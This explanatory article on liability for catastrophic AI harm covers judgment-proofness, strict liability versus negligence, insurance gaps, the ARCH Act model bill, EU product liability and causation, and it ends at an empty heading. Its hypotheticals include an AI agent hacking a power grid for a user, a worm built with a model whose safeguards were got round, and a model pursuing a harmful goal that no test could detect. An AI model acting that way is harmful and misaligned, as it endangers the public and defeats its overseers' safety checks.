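# Liability mechanisms for catastrophic AI harm: strict tort liability, escrow accounts and catastrophe bonds

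## Why ordinary liability falls short of an AI catastrophe

Liability mechanisms for catastrophic AI harm are legal rules and financial contracts that would make companies building advanced AI systems pay for very large losses those systems cause. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because one failure might cost more than the company owns. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it caused, whether or not it took reasonable care. An escrow account holds money set aside in advance with an independent third party, who releases it only under conditions fixed beforehand. A catastrophe bond moves part of the loss to investors, who lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs.

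### Torts, damages and incentives

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever harmed them. The claimant does not need a contract with the defendant, so a pedestrian hurt by a falling crane can sue the crane's operator. Damages compensate the injured person, and the risk of having to pay them gives other crane operators a reason to be careful.

Courts decide most accident cases under negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under this rule, a developer owes nothing if it tested its model as thoroughly as a reasonable developer would have, however bad the outcome. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every sensible precaution. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of activities, including blasting with explosives.

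Damages are the money a court awards to a claimant. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's actual loss, such as medical bills, lost earnings or a burnt-out building. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter.

Economists value liability mainly because it encourages people to prevent accidents. A factory that doesn't have to pay for poisoning a river will spend too little on filters. Internalising a risk means making whoever creates it bear its expected cost (the loss multiplied by its probability), which gives them a financial reason to prevent harm. When that works, the factory's owners buy the right filters without an official having to specify them.

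### A developer that cannot pay

A hypothetical example with round numbers shows where ordinary liability fails. Developer D has $100 billion of reachable assets, meaning assets a court could take to pay claimants. Its systems could cause event A, which would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, or event B, which would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance. Suppose the law holds D liable for the full cost of either event.

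| Invented example, in dollars | Event A | Event B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if it happens | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Chance per year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost to society per year | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Most that D can pay | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Expected cost to D per year | 100 million | 100 million |
| Yearly value to society of halving the chance | 50 million | 500 million |
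| Yearly value to D of halving the chance | 50 million | 50 million |

For event A, D's expected cost equals society's. For event B, D can pay only its 100 billion, so it bears just 100 million of the 1 billion expected annual cost. A precaution that halves B's probability is therefore worth 500 million a year to society but only 50 million to D. If the precaution costs 200 million a year, D's managers will turn it down, and society will lose a net gain of 300 million a year. The managers also have no financial reason to treat B as worse than A, although B is a hundred times the size.

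D is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages a court might order, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. The standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), models an injurer with assets *y* who chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), and an accident causes a loss *L* that is larger than *y*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But the injurer can never lose more than *y* in damages, so under strict liability a risk-neutral injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and takes too little care. For event B, *L* is ten times *y*, so D stops adding precautions when one more dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm. An injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

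The same cap distorts the decision whether to run the activity at all. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with 100 million dollars of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because its own penalty cannot exceed 100 million. Suppose a new system would earn D 300 million a year, benefit nobody else, and create the whole risk of event B. Releasing it would leave D 200 million a year better off and society as a whole 700 million a year worse off.

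Economists disagree about whether this problem is worse under negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, D escapes liability entirely by taking due care. If courts count the precaution against B as due care, it is therefore worth 100 million a year to D, compared with 50 million under strict liability. Shavell concluded from this stronger incentive that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence. However, his model treated care as effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found the reverse ranking when care costs money. In D's case, both 50 and 100 million are far below the 500 million that the precaution is worth.

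D's balance sheet is plausible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to its share registration statement, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then priced its initial public offering on 18 November at $83 a share, which values the 956 million shares offered by the company itself at about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Accident victims could not count on all of that money, because Anthropic's suppliers would have their own claims in an insolvency. The company has committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

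Before Anthropic's stock offering, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than 1 trillion dollars. Shareholders in a company worth that much could lose far more than its cash, so a real developer may be better deterred than D, whose owners are assumed to have only 100 billion dollars at stake. It is hard to say how much better. The valuation would help victims less, because it reflects expected future profits and would probably collapse when they sought compensation.

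### Why insurance does not close the gap

Insurance looks like the obvious repair. D would pay a premium every year, an insurer would pay the claims, and the premium would bring the expected cost of event B back into D's accounts. (Whether the insurer would also make D safer is disputed.)

D has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 faces a possible liability of $100,000, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne. For event B the proportion is 90%. A policy priced at exactly the expected loss would cost D $1 billion a year, and $900 million of that would protect other people. In Shavell's model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level.

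A statute could compel D to buy insurance, but an insurer would still have to be willing to sell it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the industry's classic tests of insurability into six. Losses should be accidental and independent of one another, and the insurer should be able to estimate their probability and size. There should also be a limit on the worst-case loss, a premium acceptable to both sides, and no moral hazard, which is the tendency of insured people to take less care. Event B does badly on several of these tests.

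Perhaps the plainest problem is that insurers cannot reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An event with a 0.1% annual chance happens once in a thousand years on average, and frontier models are only a few years old. If an insurer puts the annual chance of a trillion-dollar accident at 0.1% when it is really 0.3%, it will charge 1 billion dollars a year for a risk that costs 3 billion, and it won't have the claims data to correct the mistake in time. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, reviewed AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It found that misinformation dominated the incidents and that litigation clustered around intellectual property. An underwriter can learn something about copyright claims from such data, but almost nothing about trillion-dollar accidents. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at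 the University of St. Gallen, found that reported incidents and cases grew by 30% to 62% a year across four databases. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warned against treating those rates as estimates of loss, since they partly reflect more reporting and wider use of AI.

Correlation between losses also makes insurance more expensive. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the firms rely on the same underlying model and can only fail together, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but each year there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. The insurer must have access to that $10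 billion at all times and has to charge for it.

Leung and colleagues regard this dependence on a few models as the only new problem among the 55 AI threats they examined. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at a single client but could not readily price one upstream mistake that hits many clients at once. After event B, an insurer covering D could well also face claims from the victims on their own property, business-interruption and life policies. RAND's researchers identified five ways AI losses could accumulate across lines of insurance like this.

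### The market in late 2026

Even where insurers do sell AI cover, the amounts are very small compared with the exposure. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers a policy against AI model errors with a limit of up to 50 million dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. D would need 200 such policies to cover event A and 20,000 to cover event B. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured about 300 million dollars of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI and Anthropic were then considering using investors' money to meet large claims instead. Such self-insurance may be prudent, but it does not reduce the judgment-proof gap, because the money already belongs to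 the company.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers it on that scale. Although he has a commercial interest in saying so, his account is consistent with Shavell's model, in which a cautious firm wants insurance against losses it could pay, such as event A, and loses interest only as the possible loss grows beyond its assets. The shortage therefore affects cover for losses well below the level of catastrophe.

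Ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable for AI risks. Most policies were written without AI in mind and neither cover nor exclude it expressly, which insurers call silent cover. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in that category. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for commercial general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of the year. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in *The Information* that by April state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage.

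These counts probably overstate the retreat so far. Insurers may use the exclusions they file but don't have to, and an AIG spokesman told the *Journal* that his company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if those insurers impose AI exclusions. The policies also belong mostly to businesses that use AI, so the exclusions affect a developer like D indirectly, by giving a business whose own insurer refuses to pay more reason to pursue the company that built the model. RAND summarizes the situation as a mismatch between fast adoption and a fragmented insurance market.

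In its registration statement, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared effective on 18 November 2026, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by CBS News. The company adds that the market for AI-specific insurance is "nascent and evolving" and that it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms or at all, according to National Law Review. A frontier developer is thus telling prospective shareholders that they could be left with large uninsured losses, which agrees with what insurers themselves report. The statement is not a measurement of the industry's capacity, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can identify, and the wording is "may" throughout.

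For event B, that leaves 900 billion dollars of harm that D cannot pay and insurers will not cover. Shavell reviewed the possible remedies in 1986 and found a weakness in each. Compulsory insurance would charge D the full expected cost of its activity, but if insurers cannot observe how careful a client is, the client may become more careless than before. A minimum-assets rule guarantees payment up to the minimum but shuts out firms that could afford the expected loss. D could pay the expected loss of 1 billion dollars a year for event B, but could not show a regulator 1 trillion dollars in assets. Extending liability to a parent company helps only if the parent has money and some control. Safety regulation depends on officials knowing which precautions to demand, and criminal penalties are costly to impose. Shavell suspected that a combination would work best, and the pools through which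 nuclear operators share large losses are one precedent. An escrow requirement is similar to the minimum-assets rule but milder, while a catastrophe bond draws on the capital markets for money that the insurance industry does not have. How much of either D needs depends first on how much it owes under the law.

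## Choosing the liability rule: strict liability for frontier developers

A liability statute for D must specify whether claimants have to prove carelessness, which companies are liable, which harms count, and how long D remains liable after a release. American tort law already has default answers to these questions, and its standard for most accidents is negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Under existing law, the machines' owners could plausibly recover their losses if they proved that the company had been careless.

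### What a negligence case leaves out

Courts in negligence cases often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Halving the chance of event A is worth $50 million a year, so D would be negligent if it skipped a precaution that did this for $30 million a year, but not one that cost $70 million. Under strict liability, D pays for the harm whether or not it took the precaution, so it makes the same comparison and reaches the same answer. Sykes (2007) explains in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* that the two rules in principle produce the same care, as long as the court can examine the precaution and sets damages equal to the harm.

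Strict liability and negligence have different effects when courts cannot or do not examine a decision. A court cannot find out whether a driver glanced in the mirror before changing lanes. Courts also rarely ask whether a well-built, well-run chemical plant should have been smaller. Economists call the scale of an activity its activity level, and under negligence a careful defendant pays nothing for the harm caused by too high a level.

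*Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, applies this point to AI. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would ask whether D ran the usual safety evaluations before releasing a model, but probably not whether D should have trained or released it at all. If D had done all the standard tests and a criminal then got round the model's safeguards to run a huge internet scam, D would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak.

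Suppose a new system would earn D $60 million a year and benefit nobody else. It would also be the only source of the risk of event A, which has an expected harm of $100 million a year and which no known precaution can reduce. Under negligence, D owes nothing because it has taken all reasonable care, so it releases the system and leaves society $40 million a year worse off. Under strict liability, D does not release the system because it would expect to pay $100 million a year in damages.

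If standard testing removed nearly all the risk, D's liability would be small under either rule, and the choice between them would matter little. Weil believes that frontier AI is different because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a developer could follow every best practice and still leave a large risk. Weil's reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), adds that only strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new precautions, since reasonable care requires only well-established ones. That is slightly too strong, because in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, the court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radio receivers, although most of the industry did not carry them either. But the radios were already on sale, and a court could hardly find D negligent for failing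 to use a technique that nobody has invented.

### Would courts call frontier development abnormally dangerous?

Judges could impose strict liability on D without a statute by classifying frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. They usually look for guidance in the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. A Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) applies strict liability to anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, and Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify.

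| Factor in section 520 | Applied to frontier development |
| --- | --- |
| (a) High degree of risk of some harm | Disputed. For D, the chance is 1% a year for event A and 0.1% for event B. |
| (b) Likelihood that the harm will be great | Strong for claimants, since either event would cost billions. |
| (c) Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Strong if safety techniques are as immature as Weil believes, weak if ordinary care would have prevented the accident. |
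| (d) Not a matter of common usage | Strong for training, which few companies can afford. Using the models is already common. |
| (e) Inappropriate to the place | Almost irrelevant to a model that people reach over the internet. |
| (f) Dangers outweigh value to the community | Probably weak for claimants, because D could point to large benefits in medicine, research and business. |

The leading discussion of these factors is Judge Richard Posner's 1990 opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*. In January 1979 a tank car leaked 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated about three thousand residents, and the railroad that owned the yard had to spend just under $1 million cleaning it up. The railroad sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. The trial judge applied strict liability,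 but Posner's court reversed. He thought that somebody's carelessness had caused the leak and that a well-maintained tank car would hardly ever leak, so negligence law was adequate.

Posner contrasted this with a nineteenth-century case about a balloonist who crashed into a New York vegetable garden. Ballooning was then so primitive that no amount of care would have prevented such accidents, but strict liability would give balloonists a reason to fly elsewhere or less often. He therefore considered factor (c) the natural place to start.

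D's lawyers would compare D to the chemical company, and the claimants would compare D to the balloonist. The claimants would have the stronger argument if D's model pursued a harmful goal that no existing test could have detected, but not if D's staff had simply misconfigured a test environment. However, the court would have to choose one rule for the whole activity, because both courts in *Indiana Harbor* treated the classification as a question of law.

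Sykes thinks the outcome in *Indiana Harbor* was sensible but finds the six factors a poor guide. He considers factor (e) circular because a court that can tell whether a location is inappropriate can also tell whether choosing it was negligent. He also objects that a large risk remaining after due care does not by itself justify strict liability, because victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves and might, for instance, move too close to the rail yard. Strict liability works best when injurers can do a lot to prevent the harm and victims can do little. Most victims of event B would be bystanders, so on this reasoning the economic case for strict liability is stronger for frontier AI than for tank cars. The case is weaker when the victims are businesses that rely on AI and could have kept a manual backup.

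The later history of the case also supports strict liability. Back in the trial court, the railroad asked the judge to find negligence without a trial. The judge refused because the manufacturer had evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. When several parties have handled what caused the harm, a claimant may be unable to prove which of them was careless. The same problem could arise with a frontier model, which may pass from a developer to a cloud provider, a software company and a user before it causes harm.

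Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaces the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when all actors take reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the section and includes an exercise about a farmer who burns straw with every proper precaution, yet the fire still escapes about 10% of the time. Event B has a 0.1% chance in a year, so claimants against D would have to rely on the size of the harm to show that the risk is highly significant. The reference to "all actors" could also exclude deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who builds a weapon with D's model is not taking reasonable care.

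Weil thinks training a frontier model clearly meets the common-usage condition because it takes enormous computing resources. He also thinks the evidence satisfies the first condition, but expects that to be controversial. He writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that mechanically applying existing law would probably not produce it.

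Past decisions offer claimants little support. Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions cite a ruling that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, is not abnormally dangerous. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, Justice Pearson wrote that factors (a) and (b), which together describe a high risk of great harm, could not alone justify strict liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also usually refuse to apply the doctrine to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. That would help a developer that lets anyone download its model more than it would help one that runs the model on its own servers.

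Claimants would also have to show that they had suffered the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, because strict liability for such activities generally covers only that kind. For dynamite, that means harm from flying rock and shock waves. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts dynamite's predictable harms with AI systems that can act in ways neither their developers nor their users intended. A judge would have to decide which harms from those unintended actions are the kind that make training a model abnormally dangerous.

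A legislature could set the liability rule in one sentence. Legislation would also be quicker than waiting for the courts, because tort cases can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment and most viable claims settle before then. Weil also prefers legislation, because developers will change their behavior only if they expect to be liable.

### The case for keeping negligence

Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts might already hold developers liable for careless development, for a model's own misbehavior, and for some foreseeable misuse. Negligence also rewards safety work directly, because courts treat a failure to meet industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and D owes nothing if it takes due care. Courts could also make the standard more demanding. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a "reasonable AI developer" test, which would hold developers to the conduct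 of a prudent expert in their field.

The main economic argument against strict liability is that it could stop developers from releasing useful systems. If the system in the earlier example still earned D $60 million a year but also gave other people $80 million of benefits that D could not charge for, society would gain $40 million a year from its release, after subtracting the $100 million of expected harm. D would release the system under negligence but not under strict liability, because it would then have to pay for all $100 million of expected harm while earning only $60 million.

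Weil proposes paying for the benefits separately. With an $80 million subsidy, D would release this system and still hold back the one that benefits nobody else. Letting developers escape liability is a cruder subsidy because it is largest for the most dangerous systems. This argument is convincing as long as governments can identify and price the benefits. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to subsidize AI development, but concedes that the money may be badly targeted.

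For the very largest accidents, overdeterrence is less of a concern, because a judgment-proof developer takes too little care even under strict liability.

Negligence can also discourage companies from studying their own systems. If D investigates whether its model could help someone build a weapon, the findings may be used as evidence that D knew about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, count them in the developer's favor, or switch to strict liability for certain risks. Under strict liability, D would owe the same compensation whether or not it had investigated.

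It is less clear which rule would be cheaper to administer. Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Sykes agrees that this inquiry may disappear but warns that easier recovery will probably bring more lawsuits. *Acting with AI* (2026) instead proposes that liability depend on how much planning the user and the AI system each did. It favors strict liability for compensating victims if no usable record of the interaction exists.

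The argument for strict liability is strongest for rare, enormous harms that known precautions cannot reliably prevent. A statute could apply strict liability to those harms and leave negligence in place for accidents such as wrong medical advice or a mistaken grocery order.

### A strict liability statute: the ARCH Act

Alex Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) takes roughly this approach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for American states, so it has no legal force unless a state enacts it. Section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be abnormally dangerous, so claimants don't have to argue over the Restatement factors. The developer is strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, and cannot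 argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches any of four thresholds:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state.

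SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supports, defines critical harm with similar figures but would use them to limit developers' liability, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The first two thresholds are easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Deaths and injuries count toward them whether they come from a single event or from the cumulative operation of one developer's models over any twelve months. A hundred unrelated deaths from bad medical advice would qualify if claimants could prove that the models caused them. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, that is a much more ordinary risk than event B.

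Financial losses are harder to bring under the Act. Suppose event A consisted of $10 billion in lost sales after a model disrupted online retailers, with nobody hurt and no property damaged. The claimants would have to show that the model had disrupted critical infrastructure or a comparably important asset. Each threshold also creates a sharp cutoff. If an accident kills 99 people, their families have to rely on negligence or product liability unless another threshold applies. Someone injured early in the year may not know for months whether the Act covers the case.

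Under the bill, a frontier developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the 10^26 figure in square brackets for each state to confirm or change. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thinking and could cause harm on the catastrophic scale.

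The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes the covered models as trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill applies that test to the company. If D had once completed such a run, its smaller models would also be covered if they were dangerous enough. A rival that reached the same abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations would be outside the Act. This gap could grow as training becomes more efficient.

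All frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable, meaning a claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them. Suppose D built its system on a base model from another frontier developer, E, which has $50 billion. If E's share of responsibility for event A is 30%, the victims could collect the whole $10 billion from D, which could then claim $3 billion from E. For event B, the victims could collect up to $150 billion from both companies, instead of $100 billion from D alone.

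Victims may sue individually or as a class, and contract terms that require arbitration have no effect on claims under the Act. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure. Claimants must still prove causation. The Act leaves negligence, product liability and other existing claims intact.

The text doesn't require insurance, an escrow account or any other proof that a developer can pay, so D would remain judgment-proof for event B.

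### Developers alone, or everyone in the chain?

The ARCH Act exempts businesses that deploy a frontier model, resellers, cloud providers, end users, software tool suppliers, and universities. The exemption does not cover a company under common managerial control with the developer, so D could not protect itself by moving deployment to a subsidiary. D also could not shift the cost to its customers, because the Act voids contracts that indemnify a frontier developer.

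But the exemption applies only to claims under the Act. If a hospital gave D's model control of its drug pumps and disconnected the alarms, patients could still sue the hospital for negligence.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, goes further and proposes making the developer exclusively liable, so that nobody else would owe damages to the victims. His proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. It follows the American rules for nuclear accidents and includes a cap on liability and compulsory insurance. He argues that the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, particularly as models become more autonomous and the companies using them understand less about how they work.

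Exclusive liability would also make cover easier to buy. If the victims of event A could sue a cloud provider, a software company and two businesses using the model as well as D, and each of the five bought $10 billion of cover, insurers would have committed $50 billion of capacity to a $10 billion loss. If only D could be sued, they could commit $10 billion and spend less on legal disputes over responsibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) again finds that this kind of rule works best with insurance. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which would presumably welcome a more insurable risk, although he states that it did not fund the research.

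The disadvantage of exclusive liability is that businesses using the model would lose a reason to be careful. For example, an electricity company can install a manual override, but D can't. Under exclusive liability, the company could leave the override out without owing victims anything, so D would have to require it as a condition of supplying the model. The ARCH Act preserves the electricity company's incentive by keeping its ordinary liability, but an insurer then has to account for claims against both companies. Joint liability adds to the uncertainty, since D's insurer might also have to pay the electricity company's share if that company went bankrupt.

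Exclusive liability is attractive for catastrophic accidents if the statute also requires insurance. Without that requirement, exclusive liability would mainly deprive victims of other defendants who could pay. The ARCH Act requires no insurance, which is a good reason for letting victims sue the hospital as well.

### Open weights and the length of liability

If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the copies or force users to install a safer version. Under the ARCH Act, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the weights, or of a model derived from them, within five years of release.

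Suppose D released a model with the risk of event A, and the risk stayed at 1% a year. D's expected liability over the five years would be about $500 million. D could not reduce this liability by monitoring users, and might have no revenue from the model to pay for it. Some developers would stop releasing weights. Supporters of open models would consider that a serious loss to researchers and small companies, while Weil would reply that a release is worth making only if its benefits exceed the risk.

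Five years is also a short time for a file that may circulate indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the developer's responsibility as lasting five years, but the bill is less clear. Its general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model and has no end date, so a claimant hurt in the sixth year could argue that the open-weights clause adds to the general rule without limiting it. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. A state adopting the text should clarify both points.

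Models that stay on the developer's servers have no such cut-off. Whatever the type of release, victims have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or reasonably should have.

### Liability for defective products

A legislature unwilling to call software development abnormally dangerous could treat models as products instead. The claimant would have to prove that the model was defective, but not that the developer was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that US courts usually classify standalone software as a service, so most states would have to change their law to do this.

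Tsalidis (2026), in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, drafted such a change as a companion to the ARCH Act. The bill has no minimum level of harm and extends joint liability to distributors and deployers. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider its control mechanisms, its security and the quality of the testing before release. These questions are close to those in a negligence case, and they are hard to answer when a model misbehaves for reasons nobody understands. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in such a system.

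The European Union has chosen to cover AI systems through product liability, and its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly applies to software. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear.

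D would have several defences. The most important for frontier AI applies when the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. Where it remains, it could protect D in the cases that trouble Weil, when a model passes every available test and then fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. The American companion bill is stricter, since following the state of the art does not by itself prevent a finding that the model was defective. Under the Directive, D could not avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it was caused by a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

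The Directive also covers a narrow range of losses. Only natural persons can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for professional purposes. If event B were a long failure of the electricity grid, a family could claim for an injury or a burnt-out house, but factories and shops could not use the Directive to recover their lost output. Much of the trillion dollars would probably fall outside the Directive.

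A second EU law would have helped with some of these losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The proposal dealt with fault-based claims and left strict liability for a later review, although *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes it as partly strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A factory owner who lost money in event B would therefore have to sue under national law and usually prove that D was at fault, even though D would hold most of the evidence.

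## What claimants would still have to prove

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove that D was careless, but they would still have to connect their losses to D and show that the law compensates losses of that kind. Suppose a user tells D's general-purpose AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to break into the control systems of a regional power grid. The agent succeeds, the region loses power for several days, and the total loss is $10 billion, as in event A. The user has no money, so the victims sue D.

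### Would the blackout have happened without the model?

To prove factual causation in a civil case, the claimant must usually show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

Strict liability makes this test easier to pass. Under negligence, the court asks whether the attack would have failed if D had installed the safeguard it carelessly left out. If a determined user would have got round that safeguard, the claim fails. Under strict liability, the court asks whether the attack would have failed without D's model. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a company's model to build a computer worm. He could not have built it without the model, and he could not have built it with a properly safeguarded version either. The worm's victims would have to prove both facts in a negligence case, but only the first under strict liability.

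D would reply that the user could have attacked the grid some other way. Suppose experts agree that he had a 60% chance of success without AI and a 90% chance with D's agent. If the agent never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the probability that the attack succeeded because of the agent is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.9, or one third. That is below one half, so D pays nothing. If the user's unaided chance was 30%, the probability is two thirds and D pays for everything. The claimants win only if the agent more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. D therefore faces little risk of liability for helping skilled attackers, who may be the ones most likely to attack a grid.

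D could also argue that a rival's agent would have served the user equally well. A court might reject this argument because it would let every developer avoid liability by citing the others' agents, but the argument will get stronger as more companies sell equally capable agents.

A statute could presume causation once claimants show that D's model was involved in the attack. It could also make D pay damages in proportion to the probability that its model made a difference, or about $3.3 billion in the first example. The ARCH Act does neither. It applies to harm "caused by" a frontier model and doesn't define the phrase, so judges would probably use the ordinary test for causation.

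### Finding the right developer

Claimants also have to find out whose model was used. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. After a blackout, the grid's investigators might find malicious commands and the address of a rented server, but nothing that identifies a model.

Even if claimants trace the agent, several companies may have helped build it. A software firm might have built it on a version of D's model that another company had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite medicine as a warning. Patients struggle to establish whether the doctor or the AI system made the mistake, even though doctors review the system's recommendations and make the final decision. Claimants have even less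 evidence when an agent acts without review.

American courts have occasionally relaxed the rules for claimants in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, who could not show whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court divided liability among drug manufacturers by market share. If investigators could narrow the search no further than D and another developer, E, and D had 60% of the market for agents, D would pay $6 billion under this approach. But the manufacturers in *Sindell* had all sold the same drug, and frontier models are not interchangeable.

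The ARCH Act makes all frontier developers in the chain jointly and severally liable, except those whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause. Victims therefore wouldn't have to separate the work of the base model's developer from that of another frontier developer that fine-tuned it, but they would still have to identify the model. The Act has no equivalent of the rule in *Summers* for cases in which either of two unrelated models might have carried out the attack, although a legislature could easily add one.

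### Does a criminal user break the chain?

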